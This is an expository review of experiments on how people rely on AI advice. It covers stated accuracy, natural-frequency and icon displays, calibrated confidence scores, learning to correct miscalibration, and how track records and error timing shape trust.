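Perhaps stated accuracy has so little effect because people don't grasp what a percentage means. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. Participants gave a first answer and then saw the system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another was also told that the system was 75% accurate. A third group saw that figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against Covid.

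Neither the percentage nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the system. People's final accuracy was 54% with the advice alone, 55% with the percentage and 48% with an analogy. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so someone who always followed it would have scored 70%.

The analogies did seem to help some people understand the figure. Those who knew the subject of their analogy well rated their understanding of the system higher than those who didn't, and some wrote that the comparison gave them a useful reference point. But He and colleagues didn't test understanding objectively, and 14 of the 57 people who disliked the analogies said the percentage was clear enough without them. In a follow-up study, 248 people each saw all three analogies. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains, but relied on the system to a similar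 degree with either analogy.

The result conflicts less with the speed-dating experiment than it seems to. He and colleagues point out that Yin and colleagues found higher reliance only when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%, and that even then agreement rose only from about 75% to about 80%. A stated accuracy of 75% is in the range where the figure had made little difference in that experiment.

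He and colleagues think that participants probably overrated their own skill. In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice got only 43% of the loan decisions right. As in Dzindolet and colleagues' account of perceived utility, people who think they are more accurate than a system have little reason to follow it, however well they understand its stated accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but the loan studies didn't ask people how well they thought they were doing. It also doesn't easily explain why the analogies lowered accuracy. He and colleagues suggest the drop occurred because comparing the system to something as fallible as a weather forecast made relying on the system feel riskier than relying on oneself.

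### Whether people who overrate themselves rely less

*Knowing About Knowing*, a related study of 249 people, did measure self-assessment. Participants answered multiple-choice logic questions with an AI system that was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, they estimated how many they had answered correctly.

| Estimate of own score | Agreed with the AI | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Final accuracy |
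|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 70% | 50% | 72% |
| Correct | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 59% | 32% | 45% |

People who overrated themselves followed the AI less, as the explanation predicts. But they were estimating their final scores, which already reflected the AI's advice. Suppose two people each believe they got four questions right. One follows the AI every time and scores four, so their estimate is correct. The other rejects good advice and scores two, so the researchers class them as overrating themselves, although it was their low reliance that made the estimate too high. The table would therefore show some relationship even if self-assessment had no influence on reliance.

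The study also tested a tutorial as a remedy. Half the participants worked through four more questions and were shown the right answers, with explanations of their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their scores, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. People who had overrated themselves then switched to the AI's answer slightly more often (36% compared with 31%), but the change was not statistically significant. Among people who had underrated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% after the tutorial.

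The paper suggests that the tutorial made this second group too confident or showed them too much of the AI's fallibility. But chance could explain much of the change, because people who score better than they expect have often been lucky, and their luck is unlikely to last for another six questions. A fairer test is to compare everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, and those groups did not differ significantly in reliance or accuracy. Correcting people's opinion of themselves may still help, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

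In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people find the missing panel in a visual pattern and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, which avoided the problem of timing. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own. Average confidence was 3.66 out of 5, although people were right only 37% of the time. Some of the confident answers were no doubt correct, so part of this resistance was justified. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) also cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people whose self-confidence was better calibrated relied on AI more rationally.

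### Showing users both records

To decide whether to rely on a system, a user needs to know both its accuracy and their own. If a system is 75% accurate, someone who is right 60% of the time alone would gain 15 correct answers in 100 by always following it, while someone who is right 85% of the time alone would lose 10.

Yin and colleagues propose asking people to try the task themselves before they use a model, to learn how well they do it. Their results screen did this by showing the user's score and the model's on the same 20 cases. Using the same cases matters because a user who has mostly handled easy ones would look too good beside a system tested on hard ones. The user should also answer without help, because a score achieved with the AI's advice, like the one people estimated in the logic study, doesn't show how well the user would do alone.

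Twenty cases is a small sample for comparing a user's accuracy with a system's. Suppose the user is right 70% of the time and the system 80%, and their errors are independent. Over 20 cases, the user will score higher than the system about 18% of the time and wrongly conclude that they are better. Over 100 cases, the chance falls to about 4%. A display of both scores therefore needs to state the number of cases and, ideally, keep adding new ones.

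People seem to need more help judging their own accuracy than the machine's, at least when they see every result. In the glass factory, participants who worked with the three most accurate monitors estimated the monitors' accuracy well but significantly overestimated their own. The opposite may be true with generative AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's confidence in themselves was related to how well they did, but their confidence in the AI was not.

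Even seeing both records doesn't guarantee good choices, as the students who refused a better soldier detector showed. The records are also hard to compile when nobody checks the answers, which is often the case for chatbot users. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) concerns trust in assistants that keep giving wrong answers.

### Results with newer systems

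In recent experiments, telling people a system's overall accuracy has mostly had a limited effect. Cohen and colleagues told people solving visual patterns that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing the AI's answers, some of them from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. That is only about a third of the way to 76%, which suggests that people still give too little weight to a system that is much better than they are.

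In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, an AI that was barely better than its users. Their 272 participants judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year and learned the right answer after each decision. The AI, a conventional statistical model, was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
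| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Stating the overall accuracy made people follow the AI more often but did not significantly improve their scores, because even someone who always followed the AI would have scored only two percentage points higher than by working alone. Only the last two displays significantly improved scores compared with working without the AI. Both gave people a reason to treat some answers differently from others, but they also led people to follow the AI more often when it was wrong and overconfident.

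The same limitation appears in other settings. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which used an AI with 75% accuracy, people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Presenting the advice differently changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw visualisations of an AI's performance struggled to reject its incorrect answers.

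Professionals can also struggle to judge individual answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When their first answer was wrong, they adopted correct advice 64% of the time. This rate was 34% without a supporting citation and 77% with one, but citations also cut how often they resisted incorrect advice from 92% to 35%.

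Explanations that users can check may help more. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from a law-school admission test, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. Explanations did not bring a similar gain on the visual patterns, perhaps because people found them harder to check. Newer models have since overtaken both language models that Cohen and colleagues used, and an AI that fails on 40% of the questions gives users many more errors to catch than a stronger system would. As errors become rarer, users have less to gain from overruling the system and fewer chances to learn when they should.

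## Counts or percentages for the chance that an AI is wrong

Some of an AI's answers may be far more likely to be wrong than others, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. Suppose a program screens 1,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have. It flags 9 of the 10 ill people and 50 of the 990 healthy ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | 50 | 940 | 990 |
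| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The program is right about 949 people, or 95%, but most of its alarms are false, like those of the airport scanner in Du and colleagues' example. Only 9 of its 59 alarms are correct, while 1 of its 941 all-clears is wrong. A program that flagged nobody would be useless, yet it would be right about 990 people, or 99%.

### Why counts are easier to reason with

A leaflet might describe the same program in percentages: 1% of people have the disease, and the program flags 90% of ill people and 5% of healthy people. A reader who wants to know what an alarm means must then apply Bayes' rule:

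(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15.

With the counts, the calculation is 9 / (9 + 50). Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) argues that the mind handles them well because people learned from individual cases long before percentages were invented. It gives the example of an imagined doctor in a society without writing who remembers how many patients had both a symptom and a disease, and how many had the symptom without the disease. She can ignore how common the disease is, because her two counts already reflect it.

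They tested the idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student attempted 15 problems, each in two versions. A problem counted as solved only if the answer was correct to the nearest percentage point and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as counts.

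Part of the difficulty is the number of figures a reader must combine. When the researchers gave only the share of people who tested positive and the share who were both ill and positive, students solved 28% of the problems with percentages and 50% with counts. Both changes helped, but changing percentages to counts helped more than simplifying the list of figures.

Counts lose their advantage if they don't reflect how common an illness is in the group. A leaflet that says "90 of every 100 ill people and 5 of every 100 healthy people" uses counts, but the reader must still work out how many people are ill.

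Natural frequencies help doctors too. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive screening test had colon cancer. The correct answer was about 5%. Only 1 of the 24 physicians given percentages got it right, and their estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. In another group of 24, who were given natural frequencies, 16 got it right.

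### How large the advantage is

Later reviews found the same advantage but much lower success rates. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis that tried to reconcile twenty years of research. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that the meta-analysis found average success rates of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

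Weber and colleagues found that many people who received counts turned them back into percentages and then had to do the harder calculation. The researchers attribute this to schooling, because German students spend years solving such problems with probabilities and may think that counts are not proper mathematics. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a questionnaire study of 342 college students, found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

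Training people can help more than changing the format of the numbers. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly interpreted a positive mammogram when given percentages. After they learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did.

People also don't seem to notice which format helps them. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the results correctly from percentages, while almost 30% did so from natural frequencies, yet participants rated the two formats about equally useful. A company that chose a display by asking users which they liked could easily pick the one they understand less well.

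All these problems required a calculation that an AI's designers could do in advance. They could write beside each alarm that 9 of 59 such alarms are correct, or that 15% are. That would remove most of the reason for preferring counts, but counts would still have two smaller advantages. The designer has to state which cases the figure describes, and users can see how much evidence supports it.

### Icons, dots and ranges

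A picture can show the same counts without any arithmetic. An icon array for the screening program would contain 1,000 small figures, with 59 coloured to show alarms and 9 of those marked as ill. A dot display can similarly show a range of outcomes. If each of 20 dots stands for a 5% chance and three lie beyond a deadline, the chance of missing the deadline is 15%.

Weber and colleagues list icon arrays, tree diagrams, divided squares and roulette-wheel diagrams among the pictures that have improved people's answers to problems like the screening one, though they cite a study by Micallef and colleagues as an exception. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* also names pictures and natural frequencies as helpful aids. This is good evidence that pictures help people find the right number, but weaker evidence that they help people decide when to follow an AI, because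 a user who knows the chance of an error can still give that chance too much or too little weight.

An added symbol can change people's decisions even if its meaning isn't clear. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), people decided whether to turn something off after seeing a forecast of the risk and a label for the forecaster's confidence. A low-confidence label generally made them more likely to turn it off than a high-confidence label did when the risk was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. They seem to have treated a low-confidence forecast as closer to a toss-up. A symbol that used transparency increased the label's effect at low risks, but the medium-confidence label had no consistent effect.

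*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that recommended working hours to 51 delivery and ride-hailing drivers. Some drivers saw a single estimate of their earnings, and others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. The ranges increased trust, although the researchers had expected that showing uncertainty would drive users away. A driver who earns less than the average estimate can see that the result was still within the range, so an ordinary bad week looks less like an error.

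### When a confidence score is a frequency

A confidence score can be read as a frequency only if it is calibrated, meaning that the share of correct answers at each score equals the score. Of 100 answers marked 80%, about 80 should be right. That number would usually vary between 72 and 88 by chance alone, so a few dozen answers are too few to check a score precisely.

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of answers that were right. Suppose 100 answers have a score of 90% and 70 of them are right, while another 100 have a score of 60% and 55 are right. The gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which is 12.5 points here. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 20 points.

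A score can be well calibrated and still not be useful. An AI that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Another AI might answer 100 questions, score 60 of its answers at 100% and get them all right, and score the other 40 at 50% and get 20 right. It has the same accuracy and is also perfectly calibrated, but a user would know to look for errors only among those 40 answers.

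Calibration can also fail when a system moves to a setting where what it detects is rarer. This would happen to the soldier detector's "present" answers in the field. A score of 95% on each of the screening program's alarms would be accurate in a clinic where half the patients are ill, but 80 percentage points too high in the general population.

### Four ways to show one AI's uncertainty

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested whether people use a confidence score better when it is shown as a count. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of them cancerous. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 photographs. Participants never learned whether their own answers were right.

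The researchers assigned each person to one of four displays. The first showed only the AI's answer, and the second added its raw confidence, such as 82%. The third showed the confidence after a statistical correction, which turned 82% into 72%. On test images, this correction had reduced the expected calibration error from 11 points to 6. The fourth showed the corrected score as counts: in 100 similar cases, the AI would label 72 benign, and 51 of these would really be benign.

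| Display | More switching when the AI was more confident? | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated counts | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The table covers cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. Only people who saw counts switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more confident. When a person and the AI made the same mistake, the person's confidence fell by 2.5 points with counts, but rose by 10 with a raw percentage and by 13 with no score. Yet people who saw counts did not say they understood the AI's uncertainty better than those who saw percentages.

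None of the displays protected people from wrong advice, and the differences in the last column are not statistically significant. Across all four displays, when participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 53% of the time when it was wrong and, by the published counts, 53% of the time when it was right. Their final answers were 67% accurate, compared with 53% for their first answers and 80% for the AI.

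Part of this failure comes from the AI's confidence scores. The AI made only three errors, with raw confidence of 94%, 82% and 64%. The 94% error was on a photograph that 86% of participants had first answered correctly. Any of them who relied heavily on the AI's confidence would have given up a correct answer. That person might still have been following a sensible rule by the standard of Guo and colleagues, since an AI that reports high confidence is usually right.

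The advantage of counts may also come from the wording of the message. Cao and colleagues calculated its last number by multiplying 100 by the calibrated score twice, so a score of 60% becomes 36 correct cases and 90% becomes 81. A reader who looks mainly at that number sees a much larger difference than the one between 60% and 90%. The message is also odd, because an AI that labels one lesion benign would normally do the same with all 100 similar ones. "Of 100 answers like this one, 72 are right" would be simpler and would test the effect of counts more fairly. The result is promising, but the study had only about a dozen people per display and needs repeating before it can support a design rule.

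An earlier experiment used almost that simpler wording. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of them read how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. These participants relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of people who saw no score. The low-confidence cases were hard for people too, so they had no better answer of their own. The experiment didn't include percentages, so it cannot show whether counts worked better.

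Percentages can help in some tasks. Cohen and colleagues found that people working on visual patterns who saw the AI's predicted probability recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations written by a language model. However, those who saw the probability accepted somewhat fewer of the AI's correct answers (75.8% compared with 84.2%). The format of a score probably matters less than whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and whether users have a better way to answer when the score is low.

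### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of AI confidence scores that are too low or too high on average. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. On their own, they were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

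After ten practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. They then judged 30 more with its advice. In one experiment, 126 people did this without help. In another, also with 126 people, participants learned at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and they got feedback during practice.

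| AI's average confidence | Noticed it was wrong, without help | Gain in accuracy, without help | Noticed it was wrong, with help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | n/a | 11.9 points | n/a | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

When the AI's average confidence score was off by ten points, people lost between a third and a half of what they could have gained from its advice. Most didn't notice the error without help. They followed too much wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected too much correct advice from the underconfident one.

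Warning people about the problem did not solve it. Those with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. They had lost trust in its predictions as well as its confidence scores, although the predictions were as accurate as before. The warning may have encouraged this, because its example described an AI that claimed 90% accuracy but achieved 70%, a gap twice as large as the real AI's.

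In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied a different kind of mismatch, between an AI's stated confidence and whether it was right. Their 184 participants answered 20 hard logic puzzles and could revise each answer after seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was right on ten. The AI described its confidence as high, medium or low. Fregosi and colleagues called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

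Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated advice and by 2 on those with miscalibrated advice. Participants often gave up correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong but showed high confidence. When the advice was right but showed low confidence, participants whose first answer was wrong usually kept that answer. They had no way to tell which confidence labels were misleading, because they received no feedback and the labels themselves gave no sign of it.

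This definition of calibration is much stricter than the usual one. An AI whose answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time is well calibrated by the usual definition, but by Fregosi and colleagues' definition it is miscalibrated on the one confident answer in five that is wrong. An AI could avoid such cases only by predicting exactly which of its answers are wrong. The study therefore shows how much people depend on a score to separate right answers from wrong ones, not how much they would gain if developers corrected scores that were ten points too high on average.

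Fregosi and colleagues cite work from 2022 by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. Overstatement could plausibly help when people give good advice too little weight, as they did in many of the experiments on stated accuracy. But an exaggerated confidence score also makes wrong answers more persuasive, and Li and colleagues warn that a company could use one to push customers towards choices that harm them.

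### Learning to correct a score

People may be able to make the correction themselves if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of moving coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants decide. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores meant different things in different groups.

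| Type of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, people learned to correct for confidence scores that were too high or too low. Reversed scores were harder because high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Among people shown reversed scores, 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

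Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence *c* into the chance *v* that the person thinks it is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is sensitivity to its score. After each trial, the person compares *v* with the result, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust *b* by a fraction of the difference, and *w* by a fraction of the difference multiplied by log(*c* / (1 − *c*)). At a stated confidence of 50%, the last term of the formula is zero, so *v* depends only on *b*. The average participant began with *b* at about 0.6 and so took "50%" to mean a 65% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9, and they took "50%" to mean about a 13% chance. With reversed scores, a person also had to make *w* negative.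 Those who failed to learn ended with *w* near zero, which means they had stopped using the score but had not learned to reverse it.

These results are more encouraging than those of Li and colleagues, but the task was much easier to learn from. Participants received feedback on all 50 trials, while those judging the city photographs received it on only the first ten. Participants in the 50-trial study also had no answer of their own to defend. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who read them perfectly could have correctly judged whether the AI was right 97% of the time.

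Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can adapt to miscalibrated scores, developers might accept some miscalibration when removing it would make a system less accurate or less fair. This is reasonable when users see many results quickly and the error in the scores stays the same. When users find out the right answer months later or never, as often happens in medicine, they have little chance to learn how to adjust for the error, so the developer should correct the scores.

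## The same record credited to an AI, a person or dice

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, showed everyone the same records but told some participants that an AI had made the predictions, others that a person had, and others that the outcomes came from dice. People drew nearly the same conclusions from the AI's record as from the person's, and quite different ones from the dice. The experiments on confidence scores didn't allow this comparison because they all used AI systems.

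### Eight outcomes at a time

The researchers recruited 900 people online and dropped the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%, which left 810. Each participant saw 24 records in random order. Each record showed eight outcomes, marked as successes or failures, and the participant decided whether to count on the ninth being a success. One randomly chosen decision paid £0.75 if it was right.

To produce the records, the researchers asked ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether a share price would rise or fall the next day, given its direction on each of the previous five days. They gave people the same task, and they simulated dice rolls that counted as successes when they beat a threshold. They chose 24 patterns of success and failure from the results and showed the same 24 to everyone. Participants in the AI and human groups knew that a single AI model or person had made all eight predictions in a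 record, each about a randomly chosen asset. Those in the dice group knew that the threshold was the same for all eight rolls, but not what it was.

The patterns came in pairs. Inverting a record swaps its successes and failures, while reversing it puts the same outcomes in the opposite order.

| Version | Outcomes (S = success, F = failure) | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | S S S S F S F S | 6 |
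| Inverted | F F F F S F S F | 2 |
| Reversed | S F S F S S S S | 6 |

Comparing the original with its inversion shows how people react to more successes, while comparing it with its reversal shows how they react when a streak comes at the end instead of the beginning and the number of successes stays the same. Each participant saw every version, so the researchers could measure how a person's answers changed with the record, however optimistic or pessimistic that person generally was.

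### What people made of the count

Herold and colleagues scored each participant by taking the share of the 12 mostly successful records that the person relied on and subtracting the share for the 12 mostly unsuccessful ones. A score of 1 means that the person always followed the majority of past outcomes, and 0 means that the number of past successes made no difference. They calculated the reaction to later successes in the same way, using the reversed pairs that contained a streak.

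| Source | Average reaction to more successes | Average reaction to later successes |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.608 | About 0 |
| AI | 0.560 | About 0 |
| Dice | 0.296 | −0.136 |

When a record was credited to an AI or a person, people counted on the next outcome slightly more than 20% of the time if the record was mostly unsuccessful and about 80% of the time if it was mostly successful. For dice, the figures were about 40% and 65%.

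This is odd, because the count was most dependable for the dice. If every threshold from 1 to 6 is equally likely and a roll succeeds when it exceeds the threshold, the chance of success, *p*, is equally likely to be 5/6, 4/6 and so on down to 0. After six successes in eight rolls, Bayes' rule weights each possible *p* by *p*^6 × (1 − *p*)^2, which gives an average of 0.70. After two successes in eight, the average is 0.30, so someone who wanted the bonus should have followed the majority every time.

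A short record is a much weaker reason for trust when the task is predicting share prices. Five days of ups and downs are little help in predicting the sixth, and a forecaster who guessed would still get six or more right out of eight about 14% of the time. Even so, following the majority was a reasonable rule for the AI and human records too, since six successes are at least weak evidence of skill. The difference is in how confident people should have been, and yes-or-no answers don't measure confidence. Herold and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether participants' beliefs were correct.

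Some of the weak reaction to dice seems to come from confusion about chance. The researchers combined participants' results on probability questions, trick questions and questions about coin tosses into one score. People with above-median scores reacted to successful dice records much as others reacted to successful AI and human ones. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is only a lead for further work.

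### Two tests that disagree

The published tests disagree on whether people treat an AI's record differently from a person's. The direct test compares one number per participant, which measures their reaction to more successes. It found a clear difference between dice and each of the other two sources, but none between AI and human (*p* > 0.186). The two averages, 0.560 and 0.608, differ by little more than half a record out of 12.

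The second test, a regression on all 19,440 decisions, estimates how much a mostly successful record raises the odds that someone will count on the next outcome, compared with the inverted record. The odds rose about 14-fold when the source was an AI, 19-fold when it was a person and 3.6-fold when it was dice. In this test, the difference between the AI and the person is statistically significant (interaction of 0.297 on the log scale, *p* < 0.001).

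Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", with some intentions of its own but fewer than a person has. They preregistered both tests and describe the regression as a complement to the direct test, but this conclusion relies on the regression.

There is good reason to prefer the direct test here, because the regression assumes that everyone in a group reacts to the record equally strongly. It does allow for some people counting on the next outcome more often than others whatever the record. But people very probably also differ in how strongly they react, as those in the dice group did. If some follow the count closely and others barely look at it, 24 answers from one person are much weaker evidence about the group than 24 answers from different people, and the regression would make the result look more certain than it is.

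Even if the difference between reactions to the AI and to the person is real, it is small. The average reaction to the AI is about 85% of the way from the reaction to the dice to the reaction to the person, so "nearly human" would describe it better than "halfway between the two".

### Streaks

People who watch a run of successes can make two opposite mistakes. The hot hand fallacy is the belief that a streak of random outcomes will continue. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak makes the opposite outcome more likely, as when a roulette player bets on black because red has come up five times in a row.

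The dice group made the second mistake. When the successes came late in the record, participants' willingness to count on another success fell from almost 60% to about 45%, although earlier rolls don't affect later ones. The result was almost the same for records with only streaks of success (−0.126).

For the AI and the person, the average reaction to later successes was close to zero, and the two sources did not differ (*p* = 0.767). But the regression showed a slight expectation of reversal for the AI, with the odds of counting on the next outcome about 18% lower when the successes came late. This effect was much weaker than the one for dice and did not differ from the one for the person.

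These results only partly fit the "quasi-human" account, which draws on Caruso, Waytz and Epley's finding that people are more inclined to expect a streak to continue when they see intention behind it. On that account, the human record should have produced a hot hand effect and the AI's record a weaker one, but neither record produced the effect. People's responses to the streaks do show that they didn't treat the AI as a randomising device. But they may simply have thought that both forecasters had some skill, which requires no belief about intentions, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought the AI had intentions.

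Publishing a chart of an AI's successes in order probably won't lead most people to expect a hot streak to continue, at least when the record is this short. But people may also miss a real improvement or decline, because participants gave recent outcomes no more weight than old ones.

### Staying with a source or leaving it

After the 24 records, participants learned how many of their decisions had been right. The researchers had found most of the patterns several times, sometimes followed by a success and sometimes by a failure. This let them choose truthful ninth outcomes that matched the most common answers for half of the participants and contradicted them for the other half. In the AI and human groups, participants with good feedback got about 16 of the 24 right, and those with bad feedback got about 8. Everyone then chose whether an AI or a person would supply one last record.

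| Source of the first 24 records | Chose the AI after bad feedback | Chose the AI after good feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47% | 65% |
| Human | 88% | 75% |
| Dice | 84% | 79% |

Bad feedback made people less likely to stay with the source they had been judging, whether it was the AI or a human. Among those who had seen the AI's records, 65% stayed with it after good feedback and 47% after bad. Among those who had seen human records, 25% stayed after good feedback and 12% after bad. The drops of 18 and 13 percentage points did not differ significantly (*p* > 0.580).

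This feedback described the participants' own success at guessing the ninth outcome. Someone could do well by correctly expecting an AI to fail, and would then have reason to choose it again because its failures were easy to predict. The result shows that people link a source with how well things went for them, about equally for machines and people, but not how they respond to news about the source's accuracy.

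Overall, 82% of participants who had seen only dice, and so had no experience of either forecaster, chose the AI, compared with only 57% of those who had seen the AI's records. Every pattern appeared with its inversion, so this second group had watched the AI fail exactly half the time. The drop resembles the one that Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 after people saw a model err. There was no such drop for human forecasters. About 18% of participants chose them, whether they had seen human records or only dice.

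This may reflect harsher treatment of the AI, but there are other possible explanations. The human forecasters had few supporters to lose, and people may have picked the AI out of curiosity about something new. It is also sensible to leave a forecaster that is right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, though people may have been wrong to assume that the untried alternative would be better.

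### One mistake in fourteen

All outcomes in these records counted equally, and nobody suffered if a prediction failed. People who use a real system see errors one after another, and some matter much more than others. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) found that an automated system's failure changes people's trust more than a success does. It also found a contrast effect, in which people judge a result against what came just before it. An error after a long run of correct answers might therefore reduce trust more than the same error among many others.

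In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the timing and severity of an AI's error. Their 364 participants imagined that they were military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting children on social media. For each of 14 images, they saw an AI's label, said whether they agreed with it, and then learned the correct label. In most groups the AI made one mistake, always a false alarm. The mistake came first, last or at a random point, and an earlier group of raters had judged it either severe or minor. Participants then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

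| When the mistake came | Trust, severe mistake | Trust, minor mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random point | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No mistake | 3.40 | 3.26 |

In six of these eight groups, the AI was right on 13 of 14 images, so a notice giving only that record would be the same for all six. Yet their average trust ranged from 2.72 to 3.30. A severe mistake lowered trust, most of all when it came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was essentially unchanged by a minor mistake, wherever it came.

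The evidence is stronger for severity than for timing. The cleanest test of timing compares a severe mistake on the last image with a severe mistake on the first, and the published comparisons do not list that difference (2.72 against 2.98) as significant. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistake, timing and severity each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that they reinforce each other weakened (*p* = 0.08). Neither group in the last row of the table saw a mistake, but their average ratings differ by 0.14, so chance or the choice of images can move these averages by at least that much.

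Freel and colleagues also argue that late, severe errors hurt trust mainly in high-stakes settings, because all the significant differences between groups came from the military scenario. In the social media scenario, a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.55 compared with no mistake, which was not significant with only about 23 people per group. That doesn't show that the two settings differ, and the test comparing them found no significant difference (*p* = 0.58).

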